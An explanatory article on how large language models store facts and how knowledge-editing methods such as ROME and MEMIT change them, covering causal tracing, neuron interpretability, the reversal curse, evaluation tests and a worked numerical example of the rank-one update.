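# Why knowledge in large language models is hard to steer, edit or extend, and what editing methods have achieved

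## What does it mean for a language model to know something?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. It consists mostly of numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, which a training process adjusts to fit a very large collection of web pages, books and other writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. A model acquires grammar and style from its training text, along with facts (capitals, birth dates, who holds which office) and habits and leanings, such as which dishes it mentions when a user asks for a typical breakfast. People sometimes want to change one of these because an office-holder has resigned, a fact was wrong from the start, or a stereotype keeps appearing. Retraining the whole model is expensive, so since about 2020 researchers in a field called knowledge editing, or model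 editing, have looked for ways to change one chosen fact without changing anything else. Much of the difficulty comes from how a model holds a fact.

### From a prompt to the next word

The text that a user gives a model is the prompt. Software first splits the prompt into tokens, the units that the model works with. Common short words usually make one token each, so the prompt "The capital of France is" comes to about five. Rarer words break into several tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the specification page for one of the company's recent models, equates a million tokens with roughly 555,000 words.

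The model turns each token into a vector, a list of typically thousands of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the token's internal state, which then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the state using two components, an attention block and a feed-forward block.

The attention block moves information between tokens. For the state at "is", the model computes a query vector, and for every token up to that point it computes a key vector and a value vector. The better a key matches the query, the higher that token's score. A function called softmax turns the scores into proportions that sum to one, and the block adds up the value vectors in those proportions. Leaving out a scaling factor, the output is softmax(q·kᵀ)·v. The word "is" has no connection with France on its own, so the state at the end of the prompt gets its information about "capital" and "France" through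 attention.

The feed-forward block, also known as the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each token's state separately. It multiplies the state h by a matrix W₁, passes the result through a simple function called GELU that damps most negative values, and multiplies again by a matrix W₂:

FFN(h) = GELU(h·W₁)·W₂

In their survey *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) describe this block as adding new information from W₁ and W₂ to what the attention block has collected. The prompt doesn't mention Paris, so the link to Paris has to come from numbers inside the model. Many attempts to find where facts are stored have concentrated on W₁ and W₂.

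After the last layer, the model converts the state at "is" into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. "Paris" might get 0.9, with the rest spread over "a", "located" and thousands of others. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the calculation again to get the next one.

The entries of W₁ and W₂, and of the matrices that produce the queries, keys and values, are among the model's weights, or parameters. Training sets them through next-token prediction. The model assigns probabilities to the next token in a piece of real text, and an algorithm then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next token more likely. Training maximises the sum of log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all the tokens in the training text. No step marks a sentence as a statement of fact, so "The capital of France is Paris" gets the same treatment as a line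 from a song. Yet models acquire most of their knowledge at this stage, according to *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025). After training, the weights stay fixed while people use the model.

### A row in a table and a tendency in the weights

A language model that has learned the capital of France tends to give "Paris" a high probability after certain strings of words. This tendency is the joint effect of many weights, which also help the model complete sentences about Italy, cheese and French verbs. A database of countries would instead have a row with France in one column and Paris in another. A clerk could change the Paris cell, and every later query would return the new value, while the row for Italy stayed the same.

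Researchers still write facts in database form, as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (France, capital, Paris). Public collections like Wikidata contain many triples, so tests are easy to generate. To test a model on a triple, however, researchers have to turn the subject and relation into a sentence, and many different sentences will do. Unlike a database cell, which holds one answer, a model can answer differently depending on the wording. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin but "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with Hamburg.

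Under a test that Fabio Petroni and colleagues introduced in 2019, that model knows the capital of Germany, because one wording that brings out the right answer is enough. This defines knowledge by performance: a model has a piece of knowledge if it correctly answers the corresponding question. *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* gives this as the most common definition.

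Philosophers usually require more for knowledge. Fierro and colleagues took five philosophical accounts of knowledge and worked out what each would require of a language model. On Crispin Sartwell's account, knowledge is true belief, but a belief has to belong to a coherent system. A model would therefore have to assign high confidence to the statement and to everything that follows from it logically, and hold nothing that contradicts it. No human meets this standard either if it is read strictly, since nobody believes every consequence of the rules of arithmetic. J. L. Austin's account is easier to meet. It requires only that the belief lead, with reasonable probability, to correct conclusions on relevant matters. For example, a model that places Lionel Messi at the football club Inter Miami should probably also place his home in Miami. Robert Nozick's account adds a justification for the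 belief, and Linda Zagzebski's requires that the belief come from aiming at the truth, which nobody yet knows how to test in a model. Timothy Williamson treats knowledge as basic, so it can't be broken down into belief plus something else. Fierro and colleagues translate this into membership in a "knowledge bank", and report that, as far as they know, nobody has identified such a component inside a language model.

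Fierro and colleagues surveyed 100 professional philosophers and computer scientists and found that the two groups preferred different definitions of knowledge. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) goes further and argues that the field has no clear definition of the kind of knowledge a model might acquire. It proposes tacit knowledge, in the philosopher Martin Davies's sense, which depends on whether some structure inside the system causes, and so explains, the pattern of its answers. The definition matters for editing because an edit has to change far more if knowing a fact includes handling rewordings and consequences than if it means giving one right answer to one prompt.

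### The weights, the prompt and the knowledge cutoff

A model can also answer from text in its prompt. When a user pastes in a news report, attention can carry a name from the report to the point where the model is about to produce its answer. The weights do not change, so in a new conversation without the report, the old answer is likely to return. Researchers use "parametric knowledge" for what a model can state from its weights alone and "in-context knowledge" for what it takes from the prompt. Many chatbots run a web search and place the results in the prompt automatically, a technique called retrieval. Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish retrieval from updating the model's inherent knowledge. The prompt has a limited size, although the limit is now large. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, accepts up to a million tokens.

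The knowledge stored in a model's parameters stops at a date. Anthropic's specification page defines the "reliable knowledge cutoff" as the date through which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. This date can be earlier than the end of the training data, because people keep writing about events long after they happen, which leaves the last months thinly covered. Anthropic puts the reliable cutoff for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, at February 2025, but the model's training data runs to July 2025, according to the company's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* For Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, both dates are June 2026. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives the same June 2026 date for the newer Claude Fable 5.2.

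On 20 July 2026 Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister of the United Kingdom (Los Angeles Times, *Andy Burnham becomes the U.K.'s seventh prime minister in a decade*, 2026). A model whose training text ends in June cannot have that change in its weights. From mid-July, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Most answers were accurate, but Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current. On 15 September the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek still named Starmer as prime minister, according to a Turkish news report on the findings, TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*. The error could have come from an old answer in the weights or an old web page in the prompt.

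A recent cutoff would not have prevented every such mistake. TRT Haber also describes several chatbots quoting a weekly asylum support payment of £8.86, although the rate had risen to £9.95 in June 2025. When a figure changes, pages with the old figure remain in the training text, and for a while they may outnumber pages with the new one.

### Editing, extending and steering

People who want to change a model's knowledge can have three aims. One is editing, which replaces a fact the model already has. Wang and colleagues write an edit as (s, r, o → o*), where the subject s and relation r stay the same and a new object o* replaces o. The change of British prime minister is written as (United Kingdom, prime minister, Keir Starmer → Andy Burnham).

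Extending a model's knowledge means adding a fact where the model has no earlier answer to replace. One example is the release date of Claude Fable 5.1, which is new even to that model because its training data ended more than two months before the release. The model still has to recall the new fact from many differently worded prompts, and it may have little related knowledge to connect the fact to.

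Steering shifts a model's tendencies. Suppose users ask a model for a short story about a wedding without naming a country, and nine times in ten it writes about a white dress and a church. A company with readers mainly in India may want a different mix. The target is a proportion across many outputs, which can't be expressed as a triple, and no single story is wrong. Developers can pursue this target through further training or through activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to the model's internal state as it runs.

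Reducing stereotypes in a model lies somewhere between editing and steering, and researchers have tried editing methods on the problem. Salehoof, Ramezani and colleagues (2025), in *A Dual-Axis Taxonomy of Knowledge Editing for LLMs*, describe BiasEdit, which trains a model until a stereotypical sentence and its opposite are equally likely. The goal is therefore a score of 50%, rather than the replacement of a wrong answer with a right one. This kind of training can easily go too far. They cite work showing that pushing for parity between groups can erase valid distinctions, to the point of treating "mom" and "dad" as biologically equivalent.

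### Four tests for one edit

Editing is the aim with the most settled tests, four of which recur in the research. The table uses the change of prime minister to illustrate all four, showing what a model with the old answer would give and what a successful edit should produce.

| Test | Prompt | Before the edit | After a successful edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The prime minister of the United Kingdom is | Keir Starmer | Andy Burnham |
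| Generalisation | Who heads the British government? | Keir Starmer | Andy Burnham |
| Locality | The prime minister of Canada is | Mark Carney | Mark Carney |
| Portability | Who is the British prime minister's wife? | Victoria Starmer | Marie-France van Heel |

Reliability, the least demanding of the four measures, is the share of edits for which the model gives the new answer to the prompt used to make the edit. Generalisation is the share for which it gives the new answer when the prompt is worded differently. Wang and colleagues include differences of syntax, genre and language, so an edit made in English should in principle hold when the question is asked in Welsh.

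A crude edit that made the model answer "Andy Burnham" after any mention of a prime minister would score perfectly on reliability and generalisation, but the model would also name him as Canada's prime minister. Locality catches this by checking whether answers to unrelated questions stay the same. The standard formula compares the edited model with the original model, not with the truth, so a perfect score requires the edited model to keep the original's errors on those questions. Nobody can check every unrelated question, so the score depends on which ones the researchers pick, and a question about Canada's prime minister is a harder test than one about the boiling point of water.

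Locality is even harder to achieve when facts change over time. Starmer was prime minister in March 2025, and an edit that updates who holds the office must not alter that. Salehoof and colleagues treat preserving such past facts as a distinct problem, with its own benchmark and a separate score for questions about the past.

Portability measures whether the model uses the new fact when reasoning about others that depend on it. Wang and colleagues suggest asking which party the new office-holder belongs to. That works for a change from Donald Trump to Joe Biden, but Starmer and Burnham both belong to Labour, so a model that had learned nothing would pass. Burnham's parliamentary seat is Makerfield, as The National's *Andy Burnham appointed UK Prime Minister to 'bring back hope'* (2026) reports. He won it only in June 2026, so if the question were about the prime minister's seat, a model with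 an earlier cutoff would fail for lack of that fact, however good the edit. The formal definition excludes such cases by requiring that the model already hold the linking facts about both the old object and the new one. The question about the prime minister's wife is fairer, because Burnham married Marie-France van Heel long before he became prime minister. Portability tests can also reverse the edited fact, as in "What office does Andy Burnham hold?"

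Locality and portability can conflict. In Wang and colleagues' formal definition of the task, an edit covers the prompts that express its subject and relation, and the model's output on every other prompt must stay the same. A question about the prime minister's wife does not express the relation "prime minister", so on a literal reading the answer should still be Victoria Starmer, but portability requires it to change. Evaluators therefore have to decide which other facts should change with an edit before they can score it.

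## Where in the network is a fact stored?

Changing a fact by editing a model's weights requires choosing which weights to edit. Most of a model's weights are in its feed-forward blocks. One layer of a standard model has about 8d² weights in the feed-forward block and 4d² in attention, where d is the number of values that represent each token. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed an interpretation of these blocks in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* that later editing methods adopted.

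### The feed-forward block as a memory

Between its two matrices, W₁ and W₂, the feed-forward block computes a long list of numbers, and each position in that list is a neuron. Neuron i has its own column of W₁, written kᵢ, and its own row of W₂, written vᵢ. The block's output is then a sum over neurons, with f standing for GELU or a similar function:

FFN(h) = Σᵢ f(h·kᵢ)·vᵢ

Geva and colleagues call kᵢ a key and vᵢ a value, which are separate from the keys and values in attention. The better the state h matches the key kᵢ, the larger the neuron's activation f(h·kᵢ), and the more of the value vᵢ the block adds to the state. If a key matched only states about the capital of France, and its value raised the probability of "Paris", the pair would work much like a row in a table.

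The keys that Geva and colleagues examined were less specific than that. They took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 neurons per layer, and sampled 160 keys. For each key they collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated it most. Graduate students looking for patterns in these texts found at least one for every key, and 3.6 on average. In the lower layers, the patterns mostly concerned surface form, such as text ending in the word "substitutes". Keys in the upper layers more often matched a topic, such as television series.

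To interpret the values, Geva and colleagues applied the model's final step to each one, which turned it into a ranking of possible next words. In the upper layers, the top word matched the word that followed the key's strongest trigger for up to 3.5% of neurons. The rate expected by chance is 0.0004%, so keys and values are clearly related, even though most upper-layer neurons did not match and almost no lower-layer neurons did.

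An answer also rarely came from one neuron. A typical piece of text activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, so the block behaves like a memory that combines hundreds of entries at every lookup. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top word was not the top word of any single neuron in it.

### Causal tracing

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues searched for individual facts by damaging a model's computation and then repairing one piece of it. Their method, causal tracing, runs the same prompt three times. One example is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should continue with "Seattle".

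1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save the state of every token after every layer.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the starting vectors of the tokens that make up "Space Needle". The model loses information about which building the prompt concerns, and the probability of "Seattle" drops.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one saved state, at one token and one layer, and let the calculation continue from there. If "Seattle" recovers, the restored state carried information that the model needed.

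The total effect is the probability of the right answer in the clean run minus its probability in the corrupted run. The indirect effect of a state is the answer's probability in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. In a similar example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), "Seattle" has a probability of 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run. If restoring a state raised the probability to 0.46, that state's indirect effect would be about half of the total effect.

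Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion weights in 48 layers. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state recovered the most, 8.7 points, at layer 15 on the last token of the subject (the "le" of "Needle"). States at the end of the prompt also had a strong effect in the last layers, as expected, because the model produces its answer from there.

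They then restored the output of one kind of block at a time. At the subject's last token, the feed-forward blocks recovered up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. In a further test, Meng and colleagues restored a state but kept the feed-forward outputs for the subject's last token corrupted. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, so they had been acting through the feed-forward blocks above them. Keeping the attention outputs corrupted instead caused no comparable loss.

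Meng and colleagues inferred from these results that recall has two stages. First, feed-forward blocks in the middle layers add learned properties of the subject to the state at the last token of its name. Attention in later layers then copies the information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well.

The first of the two locations does not depend on having feed-forward blocks. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) traced 400 facts in Mamba, a language model with neither attention nor feed-forward blocks, and found the same two locations. Instead of adding noise, the study swapped the subject, for example Michael Jordan for Pelé, which avoids feeding the model states that no real text would produce. The first location probably appears in both models because they process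 text from left to right, so a name is complete only at its last token. In Mamba, however, no component specialised in the first location as feed-forward blocks do in GPT-2 XL.

Causal tracing shows which layers contain information about the answer. It cannot show that those layers' weights supplied it, because an earlier layer may have produced it and passed it on. The test with fixed feed-forward outputs narrows the source to a group of middle layers, but not to a single layer. Researchers usually restore several neighbouring layers together (ten in the "Seattle" example from Hase and colleagues), so a "traced layer" is the middle of a range. An average over 1,000 facts can also hide large differences between individual facts.

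### Does the traced layer predict where an edit works?

If causal tracing finds the place where a model stores a fact, editing the fact should work best there. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. They traced each fact and then edited it at a range of layers with ROME, the method Meng and colleagues based on their tracing results. Success meant raising the probability of a chosen false answer.

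At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, so edits to that layer worked slightly worse for facts that tracing located there. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

One weakness of the test is that ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got the same result with other editing methods, measures of success and models. The high scores are also hard to reconcile with the idea that each fact is stored in a particular place, because methods that edit layers 4–9 could change many facts that tracing had located at layers 1–3 or 16–20.

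Hase and colleagues also designed an editing task to resemble tracing as closely as possible. The edit had to make the model give the correct answer despite noise added to the subject. On this task, tracing results did relate to editing success, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

An edit can succeed somewhere other than where the fact is stored if it overrides the old answer without removing it. *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) includes an example that fits this explanation. Benz and colleagues converted GPT-2 XL's state after each layer into a ranking of next words. For "Elon Musk was born in", a word linked to South Africa first entered the top ten at layer 39, and "South" took first place at layer 42. After they used ROME at layer 17 to change the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" took first place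 at layer 24, much earlier than the model normally reaches its answer. The edit appears to have added a shortcut to a new answer.

Benz and colleagues also found that the traced layer changes with the wording of the prompt. For the Eiffel Tower's location, causal tracing pointed to layer 16 with "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 with a third wording. For the Space Needle, two wordings gave layers 18 and 14. Tracing can therefore return several layers for one fact, which leaves no clear choice of layer to edit. These examples are a few hand-picked prompts on an old model, so they don't show how common the problem is.

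### What a single neuron carries

A fact may be stored in a few neurons rather than across a whole layer. For several years, most researchers doubted that single neurons were worth studying, because many of them responded to unrelated inputs. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons. Researchers therefore trained a second network, often a sparse autoencoder, to translate a model's states into features that mix fewer unrelated concepts. More recently, researchers have returned to studying neurons. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that the neurons in a model's feed-forward layers are almost as easy to interpret as a sparse autoencoder's features.

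*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026 by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had misread the evidence for superposition. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each side, or "pole", separately. He estimates that about 90% of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. On this account, when a neuron has apparently unrelated triggers, it is usually because the neuron branched out during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

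In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI found only 1.7% of neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable. The 90% figure for Qwen3-32B comes from a different model and different tools, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz warns in *I Can See Everything* against comparing the two directly. For GPT-2 XL, Cammarata now puts the share at about 70% in a random sample of 500 neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

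Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages also depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the definition is too loose and still sees unrelated meanings in several of the examples.

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), offers tests that rely less on judging what belongs together. The researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert blocks of another Qwen model each time it ran. The model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting the next token, rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Given only the description, a second model could tell passages that activated the neuron from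 random text with 95% accuracy, although random text is an easy comparison. They still found some neurons with truly unrelated meanings.

For editing, what a neuron adds to the state matters more than what activates it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

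Even a neuron with one clear meaning can take part in unrelated facts. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the name "John" both for a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Rewriting that neuron's value to change the Gospel's author would risk changing the software's name too. Each fact also draws on many neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many before the model got a fact wrong, though most of these represented concepts related to the fact. This relatedness makes a fact easier to read from the network than researchers had assumed, but altering the fact still requires changing many shared neurons.

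Meng and colleagues treat the whole list of activations as one key, k, and the same problem appears there. The block's output is k·W₂, so editing one fact by adding a change Δ to W₂ shifts the output for every key by k·Δ. The output for another fact stays the same only if k·Δ is zero for its key, so ideally the keys of different facts would be at right angles to one another. GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons per layer, which allows at most 6,400 such keys. If a layer helps recall more subjects than that, some of their keys must overlap.

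It is hard to verify that a fact has been removed from a model, because the model can stop stating the fact while its weights still hold it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the training methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

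### Direction and wording

A database row linking France and Paris can be used to look up either the capital of France or the country whose capital is Paris, but a language model may learn the fact in only one direction. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues named this failure the reversal curse. They trained existing models further on invented statements, such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies", so that no other text could supply the answer. When asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the models did not give the right name, and assigned it no higher a probability than a random name.

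Berglund and colleagues found the same asymmetry in real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, in 79% of cases, but could name the celebrity child when given the parent in only 33%. Web pages mention Tom Cruise far more often than his mother, and those that mention both mostly name him first.

The key-value view suggests why a model that learns a fact in one direction may fail to recall it in the other. Training on a sentence that starts with "Uriah Hawthorne" teaches the model to add "composer of Abyssal Melodies" to states that represent Hawthorne. A question about *Abyssal Melodies* produces a different state, which matches different keys that training has not linked to Hawthorne. Models could work out the reverse when the original statement was in the prompt, so the failure comes from how the weights store the fact, not from the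 reasoning. Editing a fact in one direction therefore may not change it in the other.

The wording of the text a model is first trained on also matters. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li studied this in Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, a series of controlled experiments they began in 2023. They invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, a birthplace, a university and a few other details, and trained small models from scratch on the biographies. They then trained the models on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them with questions about the other half. Because they had written all the text, they knew exactly how often, and in what words, each fact appeared in each model's training text.

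When each person had only one biography, the models could reproduce the text but answered only about 10% of the test questions. Accuracy rose to about 97% when each person had five biographies that varied in wording and sentence order. Training the models on questions and answers did not make up for a lack of this variety.

Allen-Zhu and Li then tested where in a biography each detail could be read from the model's internal state. In models trained on varied texts, they could read a person's details from the state at the person's name, the same kind of location that causal tracing picks out in GPT-2 XL. In models trained on one fixed text, the details mostly became readable only later in the biography, after the model had processed the words that normally came before them. Such a model has in effect tied the birthplace to a passage of text that a short question about the person doesn't contain.

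The invented biographies are far more uniform than text on the web, where well-known facts appear in thousands of wordings, though obscure and recent facts may appear in only a few. But varied text about some people also helped the models answer questions about others who had only one biography, which suggests that a model can learn to attach details to names in general.

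## How can one fact be overwritten in the weights?

The simplest way to change a fact is fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on a sentence that states the new fact. Meng and colleagues did this to one layer of GPT-2 XL, using one false statement at a time. The model then preferred the new answer in every case, but it also preferred that answer for about 60% of closely related subjects, up from 22% before training. For example, a model trained to place the Eiffel Tower in another city would often place the Louvre there too.

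Researchers have therefore looked for smaller, more targeted changes. Meng and colleagues proposed ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which calculates the change with a formula. Many later methods build on that formula.

### The ROME update

ROME changes one matrix, W₂, in the feed-forward block of a middle layer. Editing papers usually transpose this matrix (swap its rows and columns) and call it W, so that the block's output for a key k is Wk. In GPT-2 XL, W has about 10 million weights.

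To make the edit (United Kingdom, prime minister, Keir Starmer → Andy Burnham), ROME first computes a key, k*, that represents the subject. The key is the list of neuron activations at the last token of "United Kingdom". These activations depend partly on the preceding words, so ROME computes the key with each of 50 short random strings in front of the name and averages the results.

ROME then finds a value, v*, that leads the model to the new answer. Keeping the weights fixed, it treats the block's output at the subject's last token as a free vector and adjusts that vector by gradient descent until "Andy Burnham" becomes a likely continuation of the prompt. A penalty term keeps the model's predictions after "United Kingdom is a" close to what they were. This matters because k* represents the country, not the question, so the edited block will return something close to v* whenever a text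 mentions the United Kingdom, even if the text is about its currency.

What remains is to find a new matrix W' that returns v* for k* and changes as little as possible for other keys. Meng and colleagues assume that training has already made W the best fit to the facts the layer holds. Let the columns of a matrix K be the old keys and the columns of V the old values. The best fit minimises ‖WK − V‖², the sum of squared errors, and setting the derivative to zero gives

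WKKᵀ = VKᵀ

The new matrix has to minimise the same error under the condition W'k* = v*. The standard technique for such a condition is a Lagrange multiplier, in this case a vector L, which adds one term:

W'KKᵀ = VKᵀ + L(k*)ᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second, and writing C for KKᵀ, leaves (W' − W)C = L(k*)ᵀ. Since C is symmetric, multiplying by its inverse gives the update:

W' = W + L(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

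Putting this into the condition W'k* = v* and solving for L gives

L = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The top of the fraction is the gap between the value the layer should return and the one it returns now. The bottom is a single number that scales the change so that the edited layer returns exactly v*. The change to W is a column, L, multiplied by a row, (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ. Such a product is a rank-one matrix, hence the method's name.

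The matrix C records which directions the layer's keys usually take. Nobody has a list of all the keys a model learned in training, so Meng and colleagues estimate C by running Wikipedia text through the model. Multiplying by C⁻¹ shrinks the update along directions that are common among the keys and leaves it larger along rare ones.

### A worked example

A layer with two neurons and two outputs is small enough to edit by hand. Let W be the identity matrix, [[1, 0], [0, 1]], which returns every key unchanged. Suppose there are five old keys, four equal to (1, 0) and one equal to (0, 1), which give C = [[4, 0], [0, 1]]. The layer currently returns (1, 1) for the subject's key, k* = (1, 1), and should return v* = (3, 1).

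1. C⁻¹k* = (1/4, 1), because the inverse of C divides the first entry by 4 and the second by 1.
2. (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk* = 0.25 + 1 = 1.25.
3. L = ((3, 1) − (1, 1)) / 1.25 = (2, 0) / 1.25 = (1.6, 0).
4. L(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ = [[0.4, 1.6], [0, 0]].
5. W' = [[1.4, 1.6], [0, 1]].

The edit works, since W'k* = (1.4 + 1.6, 1) = (3, 1), but it also changes the layer's output for the other keys. The output for the common key (1, 0) is now (1.4, 0), a shift of 0.4, and the output for the rare key (0, 1) is now (1.6, 1), a shift of 1.6.

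Some side effect was unavoidable because the key (1, 1) is the sum of (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the layer's output for a sum is the sum of its outputs, so the output for at least one of the two had to change. ROME's formula gives the split with the smallest total squared shift over the five old keys, which is 4 × 0.4² + 1.6² = 3.2. This split shifts the output for the rare key four times as much as the output for the common one. Without C, the formula would have shifted both outputs by 1, for a total of 5. In a real model, the side effects of using C should therefore fall mostly on inputs that the Wikipedia sample rarely produced, where a test built from well-known facts is least likely to find them.

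### Networks that learn to edit

In 2021, a year before ROME, De Cao and colleagues introduced KE (Knowledge Editor). It uses a second neural network, called a hypernetwork, which takes in a statement of the new fact and predicts a change to the language model's weights.

MEND, from the same year, starts from the gradient, the change that one step of ordinary fine-tuning would make. For a single token, the gradient of a weight matrix is also a column vector times a row vector. According to *UltraEdit* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), MEND uses a small network to transform these two vectors instead of millions of separate weights, so it can edit models with more than 10 billion weights.

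A learned editor produces each change quickly and doesn't need anyone to mark the subject in the sentence, but it must first be trained on a large set of example edits, separately for each language model. It is trained on the original model and then stays fixed, so after many edits the model differs from the one the editor was trained for.

Meng and colleagues compared ROME with these editors on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements that they built for the purpose. An edit counts as reliable if the new answer becomes more probable than the true one. Generalisation applies the same criterion to reworded prompts. For locality, the prompts concern similar subjects that share the true answer, such as the Louvre for an edit to the Eiffel Tower, and the true answer has to stay ahead of the new one. These were the scores on GPT-2 XL in 2022, in per cent, with one edit at a time:

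| Method | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| KE | 84.3 | 75.4 | 30.9 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| MEND trained on CounterFact | 100.0 | 97.0 | 5.5 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Only ROME did well on all three. Training MEND on the benchmark raised its generalisation to 97%, but the new answer then spread to almost every similar subject. The difference also showed in the text the models wrote. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the ROME-edited model credited him with inventing the first vaccine but still placed another physicist, Robert Millikan, in astronomy and astrophysics. The models edited with KE and MEND moved Millikan into medicine too.

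The choice of benchmark favoured ROME to some extent. On zsRE, an older set of questions and answers, ROME scored 99.8% for reliability and a version of MEND trained on zsRE scored 99.4%. Locality was between 23% and 25% for every method and for the unedited model. The locality questions in zsRE are about random unrelated facts, which hardly any edit disturbs, so Meng and colleagues had good reason to want a harder test.

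CounterFact is lenient in other ways. The new answer only has to be more probable than one alternative, so the model might still give a third answer. The answers are also very short. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) found that 98% of 20,877 answers were a single token for Llama 3. They then applied the ROME family's approach to diffusion models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps. Editing worked for one-token answers but got sharply worse as answers grew longer. The new value had been calculated as if all the blanks were empty, but the model writes most of a long answer with some of them already filled. Including partly filled answers in the calculation recovered much of the lost performance.

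### MEMIT: thousands of edits at once

ROME edits one fact at a time, and each new edit disturbs the earlier ones. On GPT-J it worked well for up to 10 edits and began to fail at 32. After 10,000, its reliability was 50.2%, about the same as choosing at random between the old and new answers. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) reports these figures and introduces a successor, MEMIT.

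MEMIT calculates a single change for a whole batch of facts. Let K₁ hold the keys of the new facts and M₁ the values they should return, and let R = M₁ − WK₁ be the gaps. MEMIT minimises the squared error on the old and new facts together, which gives

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Here C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over the sampled Wikipedia keys, multiplied by a constant λ. This constant sets the weight of preserving old facts relative to storing new ones, and a typical value is 15,000.

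MEMIT balances reaching v* against limiting side effects, whereas ROME had to produce v* exactly. In the two-neuron layer with C₀ = [[4, 0], [0, 1]], MEMIT moves the output for k* from (1, 1) to about (2.1, 1), short of the target (3, 1). The side effects shrink in proportion, to 0.22 for the common key and 0.89 for the rare one.

MEMIT also spreads the change across several layers, because many small changes tend to do less harm than one large one. In GPT-J it edits layers 3 to 8. For each fact, gradient descent first finds the state that the subject's last token should have after layer 8. MEMIT then updates layer 3 to close a sixth of the gap between the current state and that target. This update alters the input to later layers, so MEMIT runs the model again and measures the remaining gap. It then updates layer 4 to close a fifth of that gap, layer 5 to close a quarter of what remains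 after that, and so on up to layer 8, which it updates to close the rest. Each layer therefore contributes about a sixth of the total.

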